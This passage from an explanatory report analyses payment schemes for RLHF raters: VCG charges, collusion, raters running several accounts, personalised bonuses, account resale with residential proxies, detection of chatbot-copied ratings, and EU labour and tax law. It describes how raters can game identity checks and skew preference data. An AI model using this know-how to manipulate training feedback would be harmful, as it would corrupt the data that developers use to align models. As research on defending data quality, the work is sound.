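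The agreement is fragile, though, because a rater who reports 1 alone bears 0.170, and one who expects the other to report 1 does best by secretly telling the truth. Two strangers would therefore have to trust each other to act against their own interests, and anonymous contract workers have little opportunity to build that trust or check on each other. Friends and campaign groups might be able to keep such an agreement. An organisation that supplies both ratings doesn't need trust, because it can give both raters the same instructions.

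A developer that knows the two belong together can charge them as one participant. When both report honestly, they move the model from 0.2 to 0.44 and leave the other three worse off by 0.173, so that is their joint charge. Their separate charges would total only 0.065. The joint charge restores the guarantee, but only for groups the developer can identify. Agreement alone isn't enough to identify them, because two accounts that always agree could be colluding or could belong to people who happen to have the same preferences.

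### One person with several accounts

False identities are harder to deal with because the person who controls the accounts has no accomplice who could betray them. Suppose three raters prefer 0.2, and one person who prefers 0.8 opens extra accounts and reports 0.8 from each.

| Accounts | Model | Charges on all the person's accounts | The person's loss plus charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.068 | 0.270 |
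| 2 | 0.44 | 0.065 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.054 | 0.144 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.016 | 0.035 |

With two accounts, the person gets a better model and pays slightly less for it. With ten, the bill is less than a quarter of what one account would owe, because each account looks like part of a large majority. The person lies only about how many people there are. Every account states their true position, so a search for false preferences would find nothing.

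Paying each rater a flat fee in advance gives people another reason to open multiple accounts, because they collect the fee for each one. The developer needs to verify identities before it pays any fee or calculates any charge. Identity is easier to prove than a preference because it is a matter of fact.

### Calculating the charge

No simple formula gives one rater's effect on a real model, so the developer has to find out how the model would have turned out without that rater. In Sun and colleagues' scheme, the developer does this by retraining the model once for each group. Landolt and colleagues' electricity scheme needs less computation, because the operator can drop one household's estimates and find the best allocation for the rest without any new learning.

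A developer could approximate this by refitting only the reward model without a given rater's data, then using the new scores to estimate how the trained model's answers would change. It could also skip the refitting and use an influence function, a statistical approximation of how a fitted model would change if some of its data were removed. Either method would save much computation, but the charge is very sensitive to errors.

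The sensitivity comes from subtracting two large numbers that are almost equal. With 10,000 raters and a gap of 0.6, the correct charge is 0.000036. If the main training run misses its target by just 0.001 in the rater's direction, the calculated charge is 0.011, about 300 times too high. If the run without the rater is off by 0.001 instead, the charge is about −0.010, which means the developer owes the rater money. With three raters, an error of 0.001 in the main run changes the charge by only about 1%. Retraining is affordable and reasonably accurate for a small panel, but too expensive and too inaccurate for a large group.

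Sun and colleagues' proposed shortcuts, searching saved versions of the model or stopping the extra runs early, introduce errors of their own. The researchers argue that raters would struggle to exploit the saved versions in practice because the link between a report and those versions is so complex, but they leave a rigorous analysis of the losses to future work.

An ordinary VCG scheme also needs a central server to run these calculations and hold the money. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) does not need one in a related setting, where several parties train a model together and each pair settles payments directly at every step. It also points out that an earlier scheme calculated payments from figures that participants reported separately, so they could manipulate the training and the payments independently. A developer's scheme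 would have the same weakness if it trained on raters' comparisons but based their charges on a separate survey.

The developer also can't know the charge until it has trained the model, perhaps months after a rater did the work, and by then the rater may have left. It could solve this by holding back the maximum charge as a deposit and returning the rest later. On a scale from 0 to 1, the maximum charge for N raters is (N − 1)/N², which is 0.22 for three raters and 0.0001 for 10,000.

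The rater's preferences may also have changed by then. Landolt and colleagues assume that households' costs stay fixed across the repeated rounds of their scheme. Their bound on the average gain from lying shrinks with the cube root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes eight times as many rounds. A grid operator might run hundreds of rounds, but a developer that trains a few models a year would need a long time to reach the same bound.

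### Personalised incentives that raters can game

A developer or regulator might prefer to set each rater's incentive individually, with a larger bonus for those who need more persuading to report truthfully. Raters who notice this have a reason to seem harder to persuade than they are.

Suppose careful work costs a rater $0.06 an item and the developer offers a bonus worth $0.10 an item, which it raises to $0.20 for anyone who keeps guessing. A rater who works carefully from the start gains $0.04 an item. A rater who guesses on the first 200 items gives up $8, then gains $0.14 an item and overtakes the careful rater after 80 more. The developer gets 200 worthless ratings and then pays this rater twice the original bonus.

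*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) argues that such gaming is harder than earlier research suggested. The paper studies demand management, such as paying people to travel by bicycle instead of by car, not raters. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds. A regulator offers a payment for the greener option, a traveller chooses how to travel, and the regulator uses that choice to update its estimate of the traveller's type.

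A keen cyclist would be paid little or nothing because they would cycle anyway, so they might pose as a driver. In earlier models, the cyclist could just claim to be a driver. Here the regulator relies only on the behaviour it observes, so the cyclist has to keep driving on trips when they would rather cycle. Araldo and colleagues call the resulting loss the cost of manipulation and weigh it against the gain from larger payments.

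They prove that faking a given type can't pay in any round t for which

t < 1 + (2/I) × (C/R)²

C is the smallest loss per round from acting as the false type, and R is the difference in expected benefit between the highest and lowest payments. I measures how clearly one choice distinguishes the false type from the true one. If C is half of R, the result rules out profitable faking for the first five rounds when I is 0.1, and for the first 50 when I is 0.01. A regulator that has trouble telling people apart is thus safer from manipulation, because a faker must keep up the act longer to be convincing. But such a regulator also sends more of the payments to the wrong people.

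Araldo and colleagues ran simulations calibrated on travel choices in London, with payments of up to £0.90, and found that honest travellers did better than those who faked their type. When the regulator instead accepted a declared type at once, travellers gained by faking. But each simulated traveller had to stick to one type, so the model excludes the seemingly obvious strategy of driving for a month to qualify for the payment and then switching to cycling. The bound on the gain from faking also grows with time, so the guarantee eventually runs out.

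The argument is weaker for raters, because faking is easier for them. A cyclist has to do something unpleasant to pose as a driver, but a careful rater can pose as a lazy one by making less effort. The rater's only loss is the forgone bonus, minus the value of the effort saved. A developer can remove the incentive to fake by basing each rater's bonus on how other raters respond, as Liu and Chen do when they split the crowd into two groups, but the bonus is then no longer tailored to the individual rater.

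### Shared accounts and hidden locations

Developers buy many ratings through labelling companies, which mostly watch for fraud by their workers rather than for insincere preferences. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes the checks at Outlier, a platform owned by the labelling company Scale AI. A new worker gives a name, address and phone number, confirms the number, and supplies identity and tax documents. Platforms also block connections from commercial VPNs, which hide a user's location.

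Pay depends on the worker's country, so people in low-wage countries have a reason to buy or rent accounts from people in richer ones. They get past the location check with a residential proxy, which makes a connection appear to come from a private home. AlgorithmWatch's reporters used a false name to advertise for people to work on an Outlier account in return for 40% of the earnings. Six Kenyans told them they could get past the location check.

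Advertisements for training accounts are easy to find. A Business Insider investigation, quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to them, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after hearing of it. Internal documents showed that Scale AI had fought duplicate accounts and VPN misuse for years, and had barred users in some countries from projects to curb cheating. But there are probably fewer working accounts than advertisements. AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid $100 for an account, but the seller asked for another $50 and never delivered the account.

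The buyers in these reports wanted better wages, and none mentioned influencing a model. But anyone who does want influence could use the same trade to get extra accounts. Rawat notes that a platform's contracting process helps determine whose preferences the developer observes, and resale changes that selection without the developer's knowledge.

Account sharing also weakens quality pay. In the earlier example, careful reading cost $0.10 an item, and a bonus of $6.67 per gold question passed made it worthwhile. If the account's owner keeps 60% of the bonus, the person who does the reading gets $2.67. The developer would have to offer about $16.67 to restore the incentive, and most of that would go to the owner, who does none of the reading. A VCG charge would also fall on the owner unless the two had agreed to split it.

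Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection" and investigates flagged accounts. These systems catch some people. A man who claimed to manage a team of workers in Kenya said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and he couldn't work out why. But Outlier's statement doesn't include the fraction of shared accounts it misses or the number of honest workers it blocks by mistake, and labelling companies don't appear to publish such figures. Without them, a developer can't tell how many false identities would escape detection and be used to exploit a VCG charge.

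Checks also work less well if workers can find out how they operate. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider reviewed 85 Scale AI documents containing instructions, training data and other project material, which anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Gold questions in a file like that would soon stop working as a test because workers could recognize them.

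### Machine-written answers

According to internal documents described by Futurism, contributors got large amounts of "spam" past the labelling company Scale AI between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish and text from GPT models. They were working on a programme for Google that was supposed to employ experts.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) concludes that reliably separating human answers from machine-assisted ones is "not yet feasible" in crowdsourced free text. Detectors do much worse when someone has paraphrased the text or when the topic differs from their training material, and text that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to classify. A developer therefore can't rely on written explanations to prove that a rater did the reading, and a rating alone is only a click, which gives a detector no text to analyse.

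*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for scoring raters' clicks. The developer puts the same questions to a chatbot and groups them by its answer. Suppose that, on the questions where the chatbot chose A, honest raters choose A 70% of the time and agree with each other 70% of the time. Their answers to two different questions from this group match only 58% of the time. The score is the 12-point difference, which comes from reading the particular question. A rater who copies the chatbot says A every time, so they match an honest colleague 70% of the time in both comparisons and score zero.

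The earlier proof showed that schemes relying only on raters' reports can't distinguish an easy shortcut from real work. It doesn't apply here because the developer also has its own copy of the shortcut. Simpler scores can reward copying. In one comparison, GPT-4's answers were more closely related to people's answers than two experts' answers were to each other.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues took 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers by raters on Prolific and replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen original rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The new method averaged 0.85, and four alternatives averaged between 0.65 and 0.70. In the worst tenth of trials, the new method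 fell to 0.77, and the alternatives fell to 0.45 or below, which means they ranked cheats above original raters more often than not.

An AUC of 0.85 is not good enough to justify fines. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 raters copy a chatbot, that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that the developer sets the threshold to flag 5% of honest raters. It would catch about 64 of the copiers and flag about 42 honest raters, so about two in five of the flagged raters would be honest. The scores would be more useful for deciding whose work to check by hand.

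Real cheats might also be harder to catch than simulated ones. The method works best when the developer queries the same model as the cheats. The five models in the study, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are much weaker than those a rater can use now. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who reads the answers and blends their own view with the chatbot's could escape detection unless the developer has many trusted answers to check against. They also assume that raters are alike when they pool everyone's data to learn which answers go together. An honest rater with minority tastes could therefore score low and look like a cheat.

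Ordinary users provide no identity documents and receive no wages, so a platform can't check their identity at sign-up or deduct a charge from their pay. *Users as Annotators* (2025) filters and weights their ratings using the gap in performance between the models that wrote the answers, presumably because a user who reads both answers will tend to prefer the stronger model's. The platform can lower a user's weight without billing them or telling them. A user who sincerely likes the weaker model's style could lose influence in the same way, and would have no charge to dispute.

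## Could a developer or a regulator lawfully run such a scheme?

A developer that charges its raters needs a way to calculate what they owe and the legal right to collect it. Park and colleagues suggest that either the developer or a government agency could run the scheme, but they don't discuss employment law or say what kind of tax they have in mind.

For paid raters, a company could probably get much the same effect through bonuses, which are easier to defend than deductions. A tax on individual ratings looks much harder to justify, mainly because people with minority opinions would pay most of it. (The numerical examples are illustrative unless the text names a source for them.)

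### From the developer to the rater

Developers often don't employ raters themselves. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, describe several early arrangements. OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, to label data that would help limit biased and harmful outputs. For an important RLHF study, OpenAI found 40 raters through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Anthropic used experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk and some people from Upwork. Abungu and colleagues put Sama's pay for labelling in Kenya at about $13 to $16 a day, though that figure is several years old.

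On Mechanical Turk, whoever posts a task sets the price and can refuse to pay for work they reject. When a developer uses a labelling company, the two agree a price, and the company decides how much to pay each rater.

A charge has to reach the raters through the same chain. Suppose a developer deducts VCG charges from the labelling company's invoice. If the company absorbs them, its raters have no reason to change their reports. A company that doesn't care how the model turns out would then save money by recruiting people with average opinions, or by telling its raters to give the popular answer. In the earlier three-rater example, a rater at 0.9 would cost the company 0.08, while one who matched the other two raters' average of 0.3 would cost it nothing. The developer would need a contract that makes the company pass each charge on to the right rater, and some way to check that it does.

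### Deductions and missed bonuses

Suppose a labelling company wants to pay a rater $20 for an hour's work if they pass a gold question and $15 if they fail. It can promise $20 and deduct $5 after a failure, or promise $15 and add a $5 bonus after a success. The rater earns the same amount either way, but the law may treat the two contracts differently.

US federal wage law generally lets an employer deduct money for poor work as long as the deduction doesn't take an employee's pay below the minimum wage or cut into overtime pay. California's stricter labour code bars employers from taking back an employee's wages, and courts have applied this to losses from ordinary mistakes. Deducting money for a wrong answer would therefore be risky there, but an employer that doesn't pay an extra $5 it never promised isn't taking back wages. In the United Kingdom, an employer can make a deduction only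 if legislation, the contract or the worker's prior written consent allows it.

Self-employed contractors mostly fall outside these protections and have to rely on the contract, which the labelling company usually writes. But a worker the company calls a contractor may legally be an employee. California treats workers as employees unless an exemption applies or the business can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. A labelling company would find that hard to show for its labellers.

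A developer can also turn a VCG charge into a bonus by subtracting it from the flat fee described earlier and paying each rater the difference. In the three-rater example, the raters at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 would receive about 0.177, 0.217 and 0.142, and nobody would have to pay anything back.

A developer can offset the cost of bonuses by lowering basic pay, but only as far as the legal minimum wage. Suppose the minimum is $15 an hour, and a rater sees one gold question an hour with a bonus of $6.67. A careful rater who passes 80% of them earns an average bonus of $5.33 an hour. A developer that would otherwise pay $25 an hour can cut the basic rate to $19.67 and spend the same on average. A developer that would otherwise pay $16 can cut the rate only to $15, so an hour's work costs $20.33. Bonuses therefore add less to the cost of well-paid experts than to the cost of employees who already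 earn little more than the minimum.

### Which raters the EU directive covers

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps and websites. It covers work done entirely online as well as the courier and taxi work that has received most of the publicity. According to *EU Platform Work Directive*, a briefing from the employment law firm Littler, the directive applies to businesses that provide a service at least partly by electronic means and at a customer's request, organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them.

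A labelling company that assigns tasks through a website and scores raters with software would probably meet all these conditions. It is less clear whether a developer that recruits raters for its own models would meet them, because it has no separate customer asking for the service. The definition excludes volunteers and ordinary users because nobody pays them.

Littler adds that the directive applies to platform work in the EU wherever the company has its headquarters. A labelling company, whether American or Italian, would have to comply for a rater in Italy but not for one in Kenya. However, a rater in Kenya who works through an Italian's account will look like a protected worker. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that platforms must declare work in the country where people do it, which a company can't do correctly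 if its raters have hidden their locations.

If the facts, which can include automated monitoring, show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that it employs them. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the platform then has to prove otherwise, and that how people actually work matters more than the wording of their contracts. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

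If a company pays raters by quality, the monitoring it needs to calculate deductions could make those deductions unlawful. A company that gives raters detailed instructions, tests them with hidden questions and adjusts their pay exercises more control than one that pays a flat price per rating. Closer monitoring strengthens a rater's claim to be an employee, and employees have more protection against deductions.

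Adding another company to the chain doesn't necessarily take a scheme outside the EU platform work directive. Matheson's *The Gig Is Up* (2024) notes that the definition of platform work includes contracts with an intermediary, and the directive requires equal treatment for people who work through one. A Polish bill of August 2026 would go further by extending the presumption of employment to intermediaries, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). These could include a small agency that recruits raters for a larger labelling platform.

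EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. According to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by EUobserver, only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement urging governments to act faster, found that eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft law by late November.

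Workers usually can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law, so most of Europe's raters may have to wait before they can rely on these rules. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. But employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the platform directive, and Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are holding back in the hope that the EU will weaken it.

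An international agreement could eventually protect raters elsewhere. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy, which will bind the countries that ratify it.

### Inferring a rater's beliefs

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) also prohibits platforms from processing personal data to infer a worker's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. The ban covers several other characteristics, including health and trade union membership.

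A developer might well ask raters to judge how a model answers questions about abortion or immigration. Training a model on their combined ratings isn't obviously an attempt to infer any one rater's politics. A VCG charge comes closer, because the developer has to calculate how far each rater's report lies from everyone else's and use the result to set that rater's pay. A year of stored charges on political questions would give the company a fairly good record of how unusual each rater's politics are, and the ratings themselves would show in which direction.

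The developer could argue that it infers nothing, since it asks for an opinion and the rater gives one. That argument seems more convincing when raters state a position directly than when the developer fits a separate preference model to each rater's comparisons, because estimating someone's unstated views from their choices is close to the ordinary meaning of inference. Taking the median of reward models could raise the same problem even without payments, because it also estimates each rater's preferences separately.

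Gold questions about factual accuracy avoid the issue. A developer could also leave political and religious questions out of a VCG scheme, but raters are most likely to disagree about those questions and to care about the result.

A rater can use the bill to work out other people's opinions. Suppose two raters share a model and losses are squared, so the charge is a quarter of the squared gap between their reports. If one rater reported 0.9 and is charged 0.09, the gap is 0.6, so the other must have reported 0.3. In a larger group, a rater can work out at most the average of the others' reports from the bill.

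The directive also restricts the processing of biometric data. A VCG scheme can fail if one person opens several accounts, so a developer would have to find out to what extent it may compare workers' faces or fingerprints to detect duplicate accounts.

### Explaining and reviewing the charge

Platform workers also gain rights over automated decisions. The Brussels Times lists the rights to be informed about the systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. Human Rights Watch adds that platforms must consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change such systems, and that the directive bans firing by algorithm. A platform could let software flag a rater whose answers match a chatbot's, but a person would have to decide whether to dismiss the rater.

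Under the right to information, a platform that calculated pay automatically would probably have to tell raters more than that honesty pays best. The extra detail could make raters less honest, if they respond to it as people did in the forecasting experiment by Danz and colleagues. The platform could still use gold questions, because telling raters that hidden tests exist, and how the results affect their pay, doesn't reveal which items are tests.

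A rater who contests a failed gold question can argue that the trusted answer was wrong, and a reviewer can read both answers and decide. A VCG charge is harder to review. Honest raters pay too, so a rater can't contest the charge by showing that they rated honestly. Their main objection would have to be that the developer miscalculated it. That could easily happen in a large pool, but the reviewer can't find such an error by reading the ratings. To check the charge, the developer might have to retrain the model, perhaps several times, at a cost far above the amount in dispute.

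### A tax on individual ratings

A government imposing the charge itself would need a tax law that sets out who owes the tax and how much. Most taxes depend on something the taxpayer can observe, such as wages or sales. A rater couldn't calculate a VCG tax, because it depends on everyone else's reports, the aggregation rule and a rate for converting opinions into money. If the developer held the reports and chose the rule, the law would give a private company considerable power over each rater's tax bill.

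The amount would also depend on the taxpayer's opinion. Suppose 100 raters honestly judge how a model should treat a religious practice, and 90 report 0.4 while 10 report 0.9. If the developer uses the mean, and each rater's loss is the squared difference between the mean and their own view, each of the 10 owes about 0.00205 and each of the 90 about 0.000025. The 10 pay 81 times as much per person, and 90% of the total.

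The same pattern appears whenever raters split between two positions. Each rater's charge is proportional to their squared distance from the mean. If a group makes up a share s of the raters, that squared distance is proportional to (1 − s)² for its members and to s² for everyone else. Multiplying by the size of each group gives s(1 − s)² and (1 − s)s², so the group pays a share 1 − s of the total tax, which is 99% for a minority of 1%.

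A tax on ratings can be neutral in its wording and still take most of its revenue from a religious minority for stating its beliefs. A government could reply that the formula doesn't favour any view, since the ninety would pay most of the tax if they became the minority. It could add that raters choose the job, and that the tax is for changing a model other people have to use. In Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland (1987), the US Supreme Court struck down a state sales tax that exempted magazines on some subjects but not others. A court might distinguish a tax on ratings because it needn't mention any subject, but the government would probably still have to show a strong reason for making people's tax depend on what they say.

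Raters abroad would be difficult to tax. A tax office in Washington has little power over someone in Nairobi who works for a subcontractor. It could require the developer to withhold the tax from its payments, but the cost would then pass through the chain of labelling companies, account owners and workers. If the tax applied only to domestic raters, foreign raters could exaggerate their preferences without paying it, and a developer could avoid it by hiring all its raters abroad.

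Governments can regulate ratings without taxing them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to write clear labelling instructions, train the people who label data and check samples of their work for accuracy. These duties fall on developers, which are easier to find than raters. The rules suit tasks with a right answer or a detailed guideline. They help less with finding out what raters privately prefer, because a rater who follows the guideline instead of their own taste is doing the job correctly.

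### Taxes on labelling companies and developers

Abungu and colleagues suggest that countries where much of the labelling takes place could raise taxes on the industry, raise the minimum wage for labelling, and require companies to give workers more psychological support. The aim is to make RLHF more expensive, rather than to improve its data, and so to make it harder to build highly capable AI that might cause a catastrophe.

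They acknowledge that leading developers may be rich enough to pay the higher costs. A 20% tax on a wage of $16 a day would add $3.20 per rater, or $3,200 a day for 1,000 raters, which a leading developer could easily afford. They also expect the objection that a poorer country would not want to harm a useful industry, and suggest that aid and loan conditions could give it an incentive.

A tax on labelling companies is simple to calculate and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it gives raters no reason to be honest. It could make strategic feedback slightly worse. If higher costs led a developer to use 500 raters instead of 1,000, a lie by any one of them would move the model about twice as far. The developer might also replace some raters with AI systems, which Abungu and colleagues recognise could make their proposal irrelevant.

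Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, would tax the developer according to how its AI system affects people. They propose a Pigouvian tax, which makes a business pay for the harm it causes others, as a carbon tax does. (A VCG charge applies a similar idea to a single report.) Their example is

T = R × M

where R is the revenue from an AI system and M measures how far its effects depart from what people want, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer with $1 billion in revenue and an M of 0.1 would owe $100 million. Because the tax applies to revenue, that would take the entire profit of a company with a 10% margin.

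A government can find a large developer more easily than it can find thousands of raters, and under this tax nobody pays for holding an unusual opinion. The developer would also have a reason to collect honest ratings if they helped to lower M. It could choose whether to pay bonuses, use medians or ask people to be honest.

Measuring M is the hard part. Konya and colleagues would ask people around the world to propose and vote on statements about the future they want. Language models would then predict an AI system's effects and compare them with those statements. The voters would have much the same reason to exaggerate as raters have now. A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue would save $10 million a year by lowering M by 0.01, so it would have a large incentive to influence the voters.

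Konya and colleagues list the manipulation of people's wishes and the choice of aggregation rule as open problems. They also note that governments and open-source projects might not respond to a tax that works by reducing profits. As an alternative, they consider requiring a licence for the most capable systems, which a developer could keep only while its system stayed above a minimum level of alignment. The licence would depend on the same measurement of alignment as the tax.

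### Who should run the scheme

A developer that runs its own scheme decides what counts as harm to others, because it chooses the raters, the aggregation rule and the exchange rate. It may also keep the money. The charge protects the other raters on the panel, who may not resemble the model's users.

Suppose the public is evenly split between 0.3 and 0.7, but the developer recruits nine raters at 0.3 and one at 0.7. If everyone reports honestly, the model ends up at 0.34 instead of 0.5, and the rater at 0.7 pays 90% of the charges. The VCG guarantee still holds for the panel, but only one rater represents half the public. A developer could create such a panel by accident, for instance by recruiting from a single platform, or deliberately, by choosing people whose tastes match those of its best customers.

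A government agency might not be neutral either. If it could choose the panel and tax dissenting opinions, it could use those powers to favour the government's views. In discussing their worldwide survey, Konya and colleagues warn that companies and governments could misrepresent what people want, by accident or out of self-interest.

One proposed solution is an international organisation with an endowment large enough to support it indefinitely, so that no donor could threaten its budget. It would have no close ties to any one country, and its internal rules would prevent a single person from controlling it. It would publish its data and methods so that outsiders could check the results. An organisation that spent $20 million a year and earned a steady 4% on its investments would need an endowment of $500 million.

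This arrangement would need changes before it could handle charges on raters. Publishing individual reports could expose raters' political and religious views unless the organisation truly anonymised the reports. The organisation would need access to the developer's training system to work out how the AI model would have turned out without each rater. It would have no power to tax raters or deduct money from their wages, so it would depend on a government or labelling company to collect the charges.

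A simpler arrangement might remove most of the conflict of interest. The developer could publish the aggregation rule and payment formula before raters start work. An outside body could then choose the panel and recalculate a sample of the payments. It could also return any money the scheme collected to the raters, so the developer would not profit from disagreement. Each rater's refund would not depend on that rater's own reports. The labelling company would still pay the raters and would have to comply with employment law in each country where the raters work.
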